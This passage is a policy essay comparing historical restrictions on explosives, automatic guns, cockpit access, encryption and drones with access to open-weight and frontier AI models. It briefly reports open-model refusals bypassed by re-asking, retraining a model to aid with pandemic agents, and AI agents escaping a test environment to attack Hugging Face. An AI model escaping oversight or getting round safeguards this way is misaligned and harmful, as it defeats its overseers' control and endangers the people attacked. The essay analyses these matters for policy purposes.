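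Violent groups seldom use the newest technology. They prefer things that are cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, and reliable because other people have used them for years. A product with many ordinary uses suits them especially well because shops stock it, nobody wonders why the buyer wants it, and honest customers pay for its improvements.

A restricted technology can also become widely available later. The AK-47 was a Soviet army rifle, but the Soviet Union let its allies manufacture it and gave it to movements it favoured. It was so sturdy and simple that people with hardly any training could use it.

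Cronin concludes that governments are failing to keep such weapons from individuals and armed groups. Her main historical examples are dynamite and the AK-47. They illustrate well how weapons spread, but because both spread widely, they can't show how often governments prevent it.

### Explosives

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. It was far more powerful than black powder and much safer to carry than liquid nitroglycerine. Miners, railway builders and farmers bought it in large quantities, and in the United States almost anybody could buy it.

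Irish republicans bombed London with dynamite in the 1880s. In 1886 somebody threw a dynamite bomb at police during a labour rally in Chicago, and seven officers died from the blast and the shooting that followed. Anarchists in several countries praised dynamite as a weapon the poor could use against an army. A bomb on Wall Street in 1920, probably planted by anarchists, killed 38 people.

Britain began licensing explosives factories and stores in 1875, and in 1883 Parliament rushed through heavy penalties for possessing explosives in suspicious circumstances. The United States had no comparable federal system except during the world wars. In 1927 a Michigan farmer, Andrew Kehoe, blew up a school and killed 38 children, using explosives that farmers could buy openly to clear tree stumps. Congress did not pass permanent federal controls until 1970.

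Congress passed a federal explosives law in 1970, after what the Department of Justice's *Federal Explosives Statutes* calls the "bombing outrages" of the late 1960s. The law required licences for manufacturers, importers and dealers, and set rules for storage. But according to a summary by the ATF, which enforces the law, people without a federal permit could still buy explosives in their own state if they showed identification and filled in a form. Congress ended that exception in 2002, 135 years after Nobel patented dynamite.

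When Congress considered the law of 1970, a U.S. Senate committee worried about needlessly penalizing law-abiding sportsmen. The law let hunters and collectors who fire antique guns keep five pounds of black powder without a permit. They then campaigned for a higher limit, and Congress passed a bill raising it to fifty pounds. A White House memorandum in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library records that the Treasury recommended a veto, and that the Department of Justice said bombers used black powder in over half of non-military bombings. President Ford signed the bill anyway in January 1975.

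Controls on manufactured explosives also encouraged attackers to make their own. The bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 consisted mainly of fertilizer. Anders Breivik registered a farming business so that his fertilizer purchases would look normal. In 2011 he killed eight people in Oslo with a fertilizer bomb, then killed 69 others in a shooting attack.

The European Union restricted the ingredients for homemade explosives in 2013 but let member countries license private buyers. It later replaced this law with Regulation (EU) 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021. Private people may not buy or keep the restricted chemicals without a licence, and countries may license only a few of them, up to a fixed strength, where the public has a legitimate use. Above that strength, the EU considers legitimate private use negligible because weaker products or alternatives do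 the same job. For example, anyone can still buy weak hydrogen peroxide to bleach hair.

Businesses can buy the stronger products, so someone posing as a farmer could still try to buy them. Sellers now have to ask professional customers who they are and what they want the chemicals for. The European Commission (2020) nevertheless described the threat from homemade explosives as high and still evolving.

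### Automatic firearms

In the 1920s American shops sold the Thompson submachine gun with few questions asked. Armies and police forces bought few at first, but gangsters liked it. In 1929 gunmen, two of them with Thompsons, killed seven men in a Chicago garage in the St Valentine's Day Massacre.

The National Firearms Act of 1934 made owners register machine guns, which few Americans had, and put a $200 tax on each sale. That was about the price of a Thompson submachine gun, or nearly $5,000 in today's money. An early version of the bill also covered pistols and revolvers, which millions of Americans owned, but Congress took them out after gun owners' groups objected.

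Congress went further in the Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986. Hardy, in *The Firearms Owners' Protection Act*, calls the fight over it a "nearly-unparalleled legislative battle". Most of the Act relaxed the rules for gun owners and dealers, but a late amendment banned private people from acquiring any machine gun made after May 1986. Existing owners kept theirs and may sell them. About 175,000 of these guns remain. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and criminals have hardly ever used them.

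A ban is easier to pass if it lets owners keep what they have. That exemption is tolerable for machine guns, because a fixed stock of expensive, registered guns adds little to the danger, but it would not be tolerable for a tool that could kill millions with a single copy.

Automatic weapons have become easier to make since 1986. A part about the size of a coin can turn a common pistol into one, and people can print some versions of the part at home from a downloaded file. The ATF reported that police recovered 5,454 of these devices between 2017 and 2021, compared with 814 in the previous five years. The devices are as illegal as an unregistered machine gun, but the law worked partly because automatic weapons were hard to make.

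Britain banned private ownership of machine guns in the 1930s. It banned most semi-automatic rifles after a man shot 16 people dead in Hungerford in 1987, and nearly all handguns after another man killed 16 children and their teacher in Dunblane in 1996. Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns within months after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, and bought back more than 600,000 guns. In the United States, after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook school in 2012, the Senate rejected even a proposal to require background checks for more gun sales.

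The killings in Britain and the United States were similarly horrifying, but new gun laws faced stronger opposition in the United States. About 57,000 people in Britain had to hand in handguns, while tens of millions of Americans own them. American gun owners also have strong organizations, and the Supreme Court recognizes a constitutional right to keep a handgun at home.

The total harm a tool causes is also a poor predictor of whether governments restrict private access to it. Ordinary handguns are used in most American gun murders and are legal almost everywhere in the country, while Congress restricted machine guns after far fewer deaths.

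### The cockpit door

Passengers were never allowed to fly an airliner, but before September 2001 taking one over was not very hard. American rules allowed pocket knives with blades shorter than four inches on board, according to Government Executive's *Panel highlights FAA failures before terrorist attacks* (2004). The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not considered such knives menacing. The commission's *Staff Statement 4* notes that cockpit doors could not withstand a determined attacker and that keys to them were widely available.

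On 11 September 2001, 19 men armed with small knives, box cutters and similar weapons hijacked four aircraft and killed nearly 3,000 people. Screeners had selected nine of the hijackers for extra checks and then let them board. Within months, regulators banned such knives and required cockpit doors that could resist gunfire, grenade fragments and forced entry. American experts judged that any risk the doors might pose in other emergencies was small compared with the risk of another hijacking.

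The cockpit doors had a keypad outside so the crew could get in with an emergency code if the pilots collapsed. The designers assumed that the dangerous person would be outside the cockpit. Hijackers might force a flight attendant to reveal the code, so a pilot inside could refuse entry by flicking a switch.

On 24 March 2015 the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit for a break. According to the French investigators' report, BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet less than half a minute after the door closed. For ten minutes he ignored air traffic controllers, the entry buzzer, the interphone and finally violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA concluded that "a door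 cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides."

There had been a warning 16 months earlier, in November 2013, when the captain of a LAM Mozambique Airlines flight waited until his co-pilot had gone to the toilet, then set the autopilot to descend to the ground. The voice recorder picked up repeated knocking on the cockpit door before the crash, which killed 33 people.

Another safeguard, self-reporting, failed in the Germanwings case. Pilots who become unfit to fly are supposed to report it, but doing so can end their careers. Lubitz had symptoms of psychosis, and a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. He told neither his employer nor an aviation doctor. The BEA thinks he probably feared losing the right to fly, and notes that he had no insurance against the loss of income. His own doctors did not alert the authorities either, because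 German law punished breaches of confidentiality and was unclear about when public safety came first. Some countries let pilots fly while taking approved antidepressants under supervision, which gives them less reason to hide an illness.

Three days after the crash, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA 2015) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorized people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot leaves, a flight attendant usually comes in. The attendant can open the door, and the mere presence of another person may interrupt a suicidal pilot. This protection is incomplete. In Morocco in 1994, a captain deliberately crashed his plane with his co-pilot beside him, and 44 people died.

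Pilots' unions objected to the two-person cockpit rule because the door would have to open more often and stay open longer, which might let a hijacker in, according to Le News' *Swiss no longer thinks two people are needed in the cockpit* (2017). In EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016), 165 of 268 respondents did not consider the measure effective and appropriate, and 81 did. EASA had weighted this sample because individual pilots sent in 86 per cent of the original answers, and it cautioned that the sample might not represent the industry. In July 2016 EASA let each airline assess the risks and decide for itself whether to keep the rule.

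German airlines dropped the two-person cockpit rule in April 2017. DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017) reports their argument that there had been 1,074 hijackings since 1931 but only four pilot suicides. If the rule had prevented two of those four suicides, a 0.2 per cent rise in hijackings would have added about two hijackings.

That comparison is misleading because most of the hijackings happened before airliners had reinforced doors, and most hijackers did not crash the aircraft. The figure of four also looks too low. The BEA lists six crashes between 1982 and 2013 that a pilot caused, or may have caused, deliberately, though investigators disagree about some of them. With Germanwings, that makes seven crashes, which killed 573 people. The airlines needed to know how often an attacker had exploited the extra door openings. Many carriers, including American ones,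 already kept two people in the cockpit, and neither EASA nor the FAA knew of any incident resulting from the practice.

In February 2024 a Lufthansa co-pilot fainted while alone in the cockpit, and an aircraft with 205 people on board flew for ten minutes with nobody in charge. Stambaugh (2025) recounts in *Lufthansa flight flew without a pilot for 10 minutes after copilot fainted* that the captain tried the normal entry code five times before using the emergency code, which worked because nobody inside blocked it. Spanish investigators then asked EASA to reconsider whether a pilot should be left alone in the cockpit.

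In May 2026, EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) restored the recommendation, which is still not binding. EASA had concluded that the rule's added risks do not outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out.

Engineers have also reduced the risk that the unions feared. Since 25 August 2026, the FAA has required new airliners to have a second barrier that holds attackers back while the cockpit door is open. Airways reports that airlines do not have to fit the barrier to older aircraft. The barrier makes it safer to send a flight attendant into the cockpit, though it would not have stopped Lubitz.

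Of the five cases, this one comes closest to a complete withdrawal of private access. The public lost little, because passengers want to reach a destination and don't need the controls.

### Strong encryption

Until the 1970s, governments had most of the world's expertise in secret codes. Academic researchers then published methods that anybody could use, and in 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages that soon spread abroad over the internet. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years over the export of PGP before dropping the case in 1996. By then his supporters had printed the source code as a book, which they could legally send abroad for others to scan.

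The United States tried to limit the strength of encryption in exported software. Companies could generally export products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1997 a graduate student using a few hundred computers found such a key in three and a half hours. At that speed, finding a 128-bit key would take about 10²³ years. Programmers outside the United States could write strong encryption themselves, so foreign customers had no reason to accept the weaker American products.

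The government also proposed the Clipper chip in 1993, which would encrypt telephone calls while two federal agencies each held part of a key that could unlock them. The researcher Matt Blaze showed in 1994 that users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption. Few people bought the device. By 2000 the United States had lifted most of its restrictions on encryption exports, largely because banks and online shops needed strong encryption to protect their customers.

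Some of the weakened encryption remained in use after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-strength keys, which were by then easy to break. As with the cockpit door, a measure meant to protect the public had made a different kind of attack possible.

The harm from criminals' use of encryption is hard to see. Police can count the phones they cannot unlock, but they can rarely show that reading a particular message would have saved a life. Private access to encryption is greater now than in 1990, since billions of people use encrypted messaging without thinking about it. Nobody can recall a program that millions of people have already copied, so governments mostly work around encryption by hacking phones or putting pressure on companies. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone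 network popular with criminals, and the messages they read led to thousands of arrests.

### Small drones

Hobbyists had flown model aircraft for decades, but flying them took skill. In 2013 the Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom, a drone that cost under $1,000 and could hover by itself. Photographers, farmers, surveyors and rescue teams soon found uses for drones like it.

Islamic State also used drones as weapons. In October 2016 one of its drones exploded and killed two Kurdish fighters who were examining it near Mosul, and within months its members were dropping small munitions on Iraqi troops from commercial models. This closely fits Cronin's account, since the group bought a cheap consumer product and found a new use for it. Armed groups and criminals elsewhere have copied the method, and the war in Ukraine has greatly increased the supply of parts, designs and experienced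 builders.

In countries at peace, the damage has mostly been disruption. Reported drone sightings closed London's Gatwick airport for over a day in December 2018, affecting about 140,000 passengers, though police never found a culprit.

The United States began requiring owners to register drones in December 2015. A hobbyist sued, and in 2017 a court threw out the rule for recreational flyers because Congress, lobbied by model-aircraft clubs, had forbidden the Federal Aviation Administration to regulate model aircraft. Congress restored registration that December. Since then, regulators in the United States and the European Union have required most drones to broadcast an identifying number and their position by radio.

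Almost any adult can still buy and fly a drone. Registration helps police find a careless owner but does little against an attacker, who can build a drone from parts or disable the transmitter. DJI dominates the market, so it could do more than most regulators. It once programmed its drones not to fly near airports and other sensitive places, and in 2017 it extended this to much of Iraq and Syria, although some users found ways around the block. In 2025 it replaced most of its restrictions in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

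### What predicts lasting private access

The claim that societies withdraw a tool once it becomes dangerous enough is hard to refute unless the threshold is set in advance, because any tool still on sale can be called not yet dangerous enough. Taken at face value, the claim fits airliners well, explosives and machine guns partly, drones hardly at all, and encryption not at all.

| Tool | Can people copy it digitally? | Private lawful use | Organized defenders | Private access today |
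|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | No | Some, mostly by businesses | Black-powder shooters | Permit needed for most |
| Automatic firearms (US) | Some conversion parts | Little | Strong, but mostly for other guns | Old registered guns only |
| Control of an airliner | No | None for passengers | None | None |
| Strong encryption | Yes | Almost everyone | Technology companies and programmers | Nearly unrestricted |
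| Small drones | Designs, but not motors or batteries | Common | Hobbyists and businesses | Easy, with registration |

Control over private access seems to depend most on whether a tool can be copied. Dynamite has to come from a factory and travel by road, so officials can inspect the factory and stop the truck. Encryption software can be copied, and it spread before the government could decide what to do about it. Open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, can be copied too. The conversion parts for pistols show that even a physical tool can become partly copyable.

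A tool's lawful uses affect how strictly it can be regulated. The European Union could ban private use of concentrated chemicals because weaker ones met most private needs, and locking cockpit doors did not inconvenience passengers. But encryption weak enough for the police to break would also leave a bank's customers exposed to thieves.

Visible harm mostly affects when governments restrict dangerous tools. Nearly all the restrictions followed explosions or massacres, with delays ranging from days to decades. Whether governments act at all depends more on who would lose from a restriction. Black-powder shooters won an exemption for a substance that bombers used constantly, because the shooters had organized and the victims of future bombings could not. Rules are easier to enforce when there are few suppliers and buyers can't make the product themselves.

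These five cases only suggest a pattern. If each of the five factors is either present or absent, there are 32 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. Many other explanations would also fit. The cases are famous, and four draw heavily on American history. They are also not independent, since the attacks of September 2001 led to new rules for both explosives and airliners.

The more serious problem is scale. The deadliest event in any of the five cases killed about 3,000 people, so governments could respond after the harm was done. That would be too late for a contagious pathogen, because its first use might do the most harm.

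## Whether individuals will keep control of the most powerful tools

Encryption stayed in private hands because anybody could copy the software. AI models are software too, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most capable models on computers they control and sell access over the internet, so customers never have a copy. Other developers, including several Chinese companies, make their models open-weight by publishing the parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

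Whether individuals control a tool therefore breaks down into four questions:

- Can they own it, in the sense of keeping a copy that nobody can take back?
- Can they use it without anyone's permission?
- Can they use it without anyone watching?
- Can they direct what it does?

The answers can differ for the same tool. Drivers own their cars, for example, but need a licence to drive them on public roads. For AI, the answers depend mostly on whose computer runs the model. A *frontier* model is one of the most capable of its time.

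| | Open-weight model on one's own machine | Frontier model on general sale | Restricted frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own it? | Yes | No | No |
| Use it without permission? | Yes | An account is enough, but the provider can close it | No, users must apply |
| Use it unwatched? | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Direct it? | Yes, once the owner removes any safeguards | Within the provider's limits | Within wider limits |

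### Why capability spreads

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how powerful AI can reach more and more people while the largest developers stay ahead. They treat a model's performance as the result of two conversions:

**performance = A(H(money))**

H is the number of calculations a dollar buys, and it rises as chips get cheaper. A is the performance a model gets from each calculation, and it rises as researchers find better training methods. Either improvement lets developers with small budgets train models that used to require large budgets, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets developers with large budgets train better models than anyone could before, which they call the performance effect.

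The access effect can be fast. Training a program to recognize images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. In 2022 a company called Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for a tenth of the price, which would mean the cost halved about every seven months. If the cost of a dangerous model fell at this pace, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $1 million five or six years later. If one developer published the model's parameters, others could use it without paying to train it.

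Because of the performance effect, the developers that spend the most will probably discover dangerous capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to watch those developers closely and to use the time before others catch up. They also suggest using the strongest models for defence, for instance to find flaws in software before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. They doubt this would work everywhere, since biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker.

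Individuals could lose control of the most powerful tools and still control tools powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, which is all that Huemer's argument requires. If an open model could guide a beginner through making a contagious pathogen, a better model in a company's data centre would not make the open one any safer.

### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

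*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network with no defenders, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this second result less weight because it rests on fewer tests.

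| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, tests during 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The October estimates come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI thought the gap in hacking ability between open models and the frontier had narrowed, but Epoch AI's later figure is near the top of AISI's range. The two organizations use different tests, so the gap may not have changed. The claim that open models have stayed within a year of the frontier is safer than the claim that they are catching up.

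The same lag can also mean very different gaps in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its figures don't show whether open models will make similar jumps. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder, a joint British and American test of a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, found that it helped with attacks without refusing and beat GLM-5.2, but still trailed the American leaders by a wide margin.

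Individuals face a longer lag behind the frontier because the largest open models need more powerful machines than most people own. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched frontier performance within a year. Someone unwilling to wait can rent a server, but its owner could then notice how it is being used.

Price is less of an obstacle. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. Safeguards in open models are not much of an obstacle either. V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Nielsen cites an experiment in which Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents.

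### What providers can refuse

A provider that runs a model itself can record requests, refuse some of them and close the accounts of people who misuse it. In August 2026 OpenAI suspected that its new model, Astra, had reached the level of hacking ability it calls Critical. IT Pro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* quotes the definition, which includes finding unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave only a small group access to the model's full hacking capabilities.

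OpenAI has since widened access, but only to people it approves. In November it launched a cybersecurity model that Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes as a version of Astra. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* invites security teams to apply through a programme called Daybreak. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* says access to an earlier Daybreak model required, among other things, identity checks, monitoring, approved uses and legal declarations. In OpenAI's own test, that model completed 95 per cent of requests for help with advanced attack techniques, compared with 1.5 per cent for the general model it was based on, with its normal safeguards.

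Anthropic sells one model under two names. Fable is on general sale and blocks high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research. Mythos has looser limits, and organizations can apply for it through verification programmes for security and the life sciences. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers instead. Anthropic says the November version of Fable blocks about 55 per cent fewer requests than the previous one and is just as safe.

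Mythos is also reaching more organizations. Business customers can use it to scan their own code without joining the verification programme. At the end of November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that verified American government security teams could use it too. The users are mostly institutions, although Daybreak also accepts approved individuals.

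Even governments depend on the provider to let them test a model before release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic for the first time left AISI out of its testing before the September release. AISI tested the November model in advance.

Customers have accepted monitoring less readily than refusals. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all requests to its strongest models for 30 days to detect new kinds of attack. Customers who were used to leaving no records objected. *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz) describes the compromise that followed in November. Business customers must still keep the records, but they can store them in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Software scans the records for signs of an attack and alerts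 both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic cannot read the records.

This resembles the sniffer dog in the section on institutions, since the provider learns that something is wrong and little else. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says that some misuse involves people using a customer's stolen login details, and alerting the customer should work well against them. It works less well if the customer is the attacker. OpenAI is testing a way to hide requests even from itself while its model processes them. If that becomes common, approved businesses could have nearly as much privacy as somebody running an open model at home.

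Restrictions can also hinder defenders. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, its security staff could not use frontier models to respond, according to an engineer quoted by IT Pro. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face defended itself with an open model instead. OpenAI's new access programme is partly meant to prevent defenders from being blocked in this way.

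### The rules at the end of 2026

Most of these restrictions are company policies, which companies can change at any time. The law mainly requires developers to assess dangers and disclose what they are doing about them.

The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. Developers who publish a model openly are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model is in this class. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to withdraw a model. A withdrawal order would stop a company from selling access, but would not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

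Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and a similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027. Neither law bans open-weight models or requires users to obtain a licence. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework excludes open models. A private person in Europe or the United States can still lawfully download and run the best open model, although using it to attack someone is a crime.

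### What a four-month lead allows

Open models give no warning before they match a closed one, so defenders have to use the lead while it lasts. In cybersecurity they must find the flaws in their software, write repairs and get people to install them. Suppose finding and repairing a flaw takes 30 days, and after that half of the remaining vulnerable machines install the repair in every period of *h* days. If the lead lasts L days, then

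**share still vulnerable when the lead ends = 0.5^((L − 30) ÷ h)**

| Kind of system (illustrative) | Time for half to install | Unrepaired after 4 months | Unrepaired after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser that updates itself | 7 days | 0.01% | Almost none |
| Ordinary company software | 30 days | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Hospital or factory equipment | 90 days | 50% | 25% |

Four months is more than enough time to fix a flaw in a browser, but far too little to fix one in a factory. If finding and repairing the flaw took 60 days instead of 30, a quarter of the company machines would still be vulnerable after four months. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos reveals a growing security gap* that AI already finds flaws far faster than companies can repair them.

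The table is too optimistic in one respect, because publishing a repair helps attackers work out what was wrong. An Anthropic study quoted by The Decoder found that one person with AI could turn a month's worth of repairs into working attacks in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open model, GLM-5.3, had turned Firefox repairs into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, when the repairs were public but had not yet reached users. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) describes an attacker who needed nine hours to exploit a flaw after it became public. Once a repair is out, therefore, the months left in the lead hardly matter, and safety depends on how quickly people install the repair.

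Defenders seem to be using the time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a jump in disclosed software flaws after Mythos appeared. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told Anthropic that each new model had left fewer and subtler flaws to find, but that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many as the version before it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, described earlier, searching eventually favours the defender because a program has a fixed number of flaws. Mozilla's experience suggests that a better AI model can find flaws that an older one would never find, however long it searched, so defenders may have to repeat the search with every generation.

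Defenders also need access early. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company held back wide access to Mythos for four months to build safeguards, according to *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). A delay that long could leave defenders outside the first group with no lead. But withholding a model also slows imitators, who can't train their own systems on its answers without access to them. Amodei worries that such copies would inherit the dangerous abilities without the safeguards.

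Much less can be done in four months to defend against biological threats. Companies can update the software that screens DNA orders in that time, but the American screening rules described earlier take 340 days to come fully into force, and installing clean-air equipment across a country would take years. Four months would be far too short if governments waited for a dangerous model to appear, but they can start earlier because the general direction of AI progress is visible well in advance.

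### Keeping AI scarce or preparing for it to spread

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for non-proliferation. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They want governments to track advanced AI chips much as they track nuclear material, so that terrorists and hostile states cannot get the chips. They also want developers to guard their models against theft and build in safeguards against misuse.

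"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes deterrence between rival governments, in which each country threatens to sabotage any project that might give another country total dominance. Barnett and Scher point out that this would be hard to combine with non-proliferation, because security would have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing an AI model but poor enough to let other states see the project and disrupt it.

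In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, contrasts AI with uranium enrichment. Enriching uranium has stayed difficult for eighty years, but an AI capability that needs a huge data centre at first needs less and less computing power later. She argues that controlling it would therefore eventually mean monitoring everybody's computers. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants society to use it to prepare.

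The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think non-proliferation would be hard to enforce and would leave the world dependent on a few companies, whose failures would affect everyone. They also think the best place to stop misuse is usually outside the model. For example, an email company can see that the same message has gone to a million strangers, while the model that wrote it has no information showing whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster.

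Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades because organizations are slow to adopt new methods. This is plausible for hospitals and banks, but it is less reassuring about criminals, who don't need a committee's approval to use a new tool. The slowness of legitimate organizations also leaves flaws in their software unfixed.

Concern about tyranny is another reason to spread access. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, want frontier AI to remain available to many parties, within and across countries, so that whoever controls the best systems cannot take over. This fits the earlier argument for sharing AI among accountable organizations to prevent coups. It does not require anyone to publish a model's parameters, because many competing companies could sell supervised access.

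Nielsen calls the usual way of handling new technology a "just-in-time" strategy, in which people mostly allow innovation and deal with problems as they appear. He thinks this has worked for thousands of inventions and expects it to keep working with AI in the short term. But he thinks that if AI came to outperform people at nearly everything, it could advance faster than institutions can respond, and individuals would suddenly become far more capable unless somebody denied them its benefits. Barnett and Scher think developers will probably release highly capable models openly unless governments intervene more strongly.

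### Evidence that could decide between them

Much of the dispute concerns how two periods compare. Let D be the time from defenders' first access to a dangerous capability until adequate protection is in place, and L the time until attackers can get it. Then

**months of exposure = D − L**, or zero if L is longer

Suppose D is 18 months and L is four, so people are exposed for 14 months. Controls on chips and models that doubled the lead to eight months would cut the exposure to ten. With the lead still at four months, preparation that halved D would cut the exposure to five. If D were three months, no controls would be necessary. If adequate protection were impossible, D would be infinite, and only permanent control could help.

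Two kinds of evidence would show which case applies. Governments could publish how long hospitals, banks and power companies take to install important security fixes, which would give a value of D for cybersecurity. Researchers could also check whether losses from hacking jump each time an open model reaches the level of an earlier closed one. If they do, defenders are not using the lead well enough, but if losses stay about the same, that supports Toner and the advocates of resilience. Forecasters should state their predictions before each open model comes out, since either side could otherwise explain away a bad year.

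For biology, the best evidence would come from repeating the laboratory trial of novices using AI, this time with current open models whose safeguards have been removed. Unannounced test orders could show how often DNA companies would catch a real attacker. A low success rate among novices or a high detection rate would weaken the case for restricting models, but neither would be much evidence of what a skilled attacker could do.

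Non-proliferation also has to be possible, which depends on how many advanced chips a person needs to train or run a model above the danger level. If dangerous models can run on a home computer a year after the first one appears, the lag Epoch AI estimated for general capability, non-proliferation delays their spread by only about a year.

On present evidence, the answer probably differs between fields. In cybersecurity, a short period of restricted access followed by wide release seems reasonable, because defenders can repair software quickly when they try and need good AI to do it. Protecting people against an engineered pandemic takes much longer than any measured lead. That is a good reason to keep models with dangerous biological abilities from becoming open-weight, and an even better reason to start building the defences now, because the restriction may not last.

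### Control by nobody

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic soon disclosed a similar incident involving its own models. Nobody had authorized these attacks, so even the companies that owned the agents had briefly failed to control them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could also lose control slowly, without any AI system breaking its instructions. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not work without people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Ordinary people therefore have influence even where they cannot vote, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to fight.

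If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, every company and government department has a reason to use it in place of people. Each replacement may be sensible and legal. But if the economy hardly needs workers, employers have less reason to pay them, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since many of their rulers have been able to govern without taxes or elections.

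Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another. Companies that grew rich from AI could buy political influence and use it to get laws that favoured further automation. AI systems that produced most news and entertainment could make the result seem normal. People who tried to slow the process would fall behind competitors who didn't. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence could become permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe.

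The main objection is that people would still own the machines. If AI systems do what their owners and users want, people can tell them to protect human interests, warn when humans are losing influence and help design better laws. People can also have power without working. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut pensions.

Pensioners show that people can lose their jobs without losing control, but they may not be a good guide. They live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, in states that still need human officials and police. Ownership is also very unequal, and property rights last only as long as somebody with power enforces them. A person with no shares and no job would depend entirely on the vote. Even an AI system that faithfully served that person would compete with the far larger systems run by companies and governments.

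The weakest part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is the assumption that competition will defeat deliberate cooperation. Countries have agreed on limits to working hours and child labour although each could have gained by ignoring them, and they could make similar agreements to keep people in charge of courts, armies and elections. Such agreements would be easier to reach while governments still need human workers and soldiers, because those people can refuse to cooperate.

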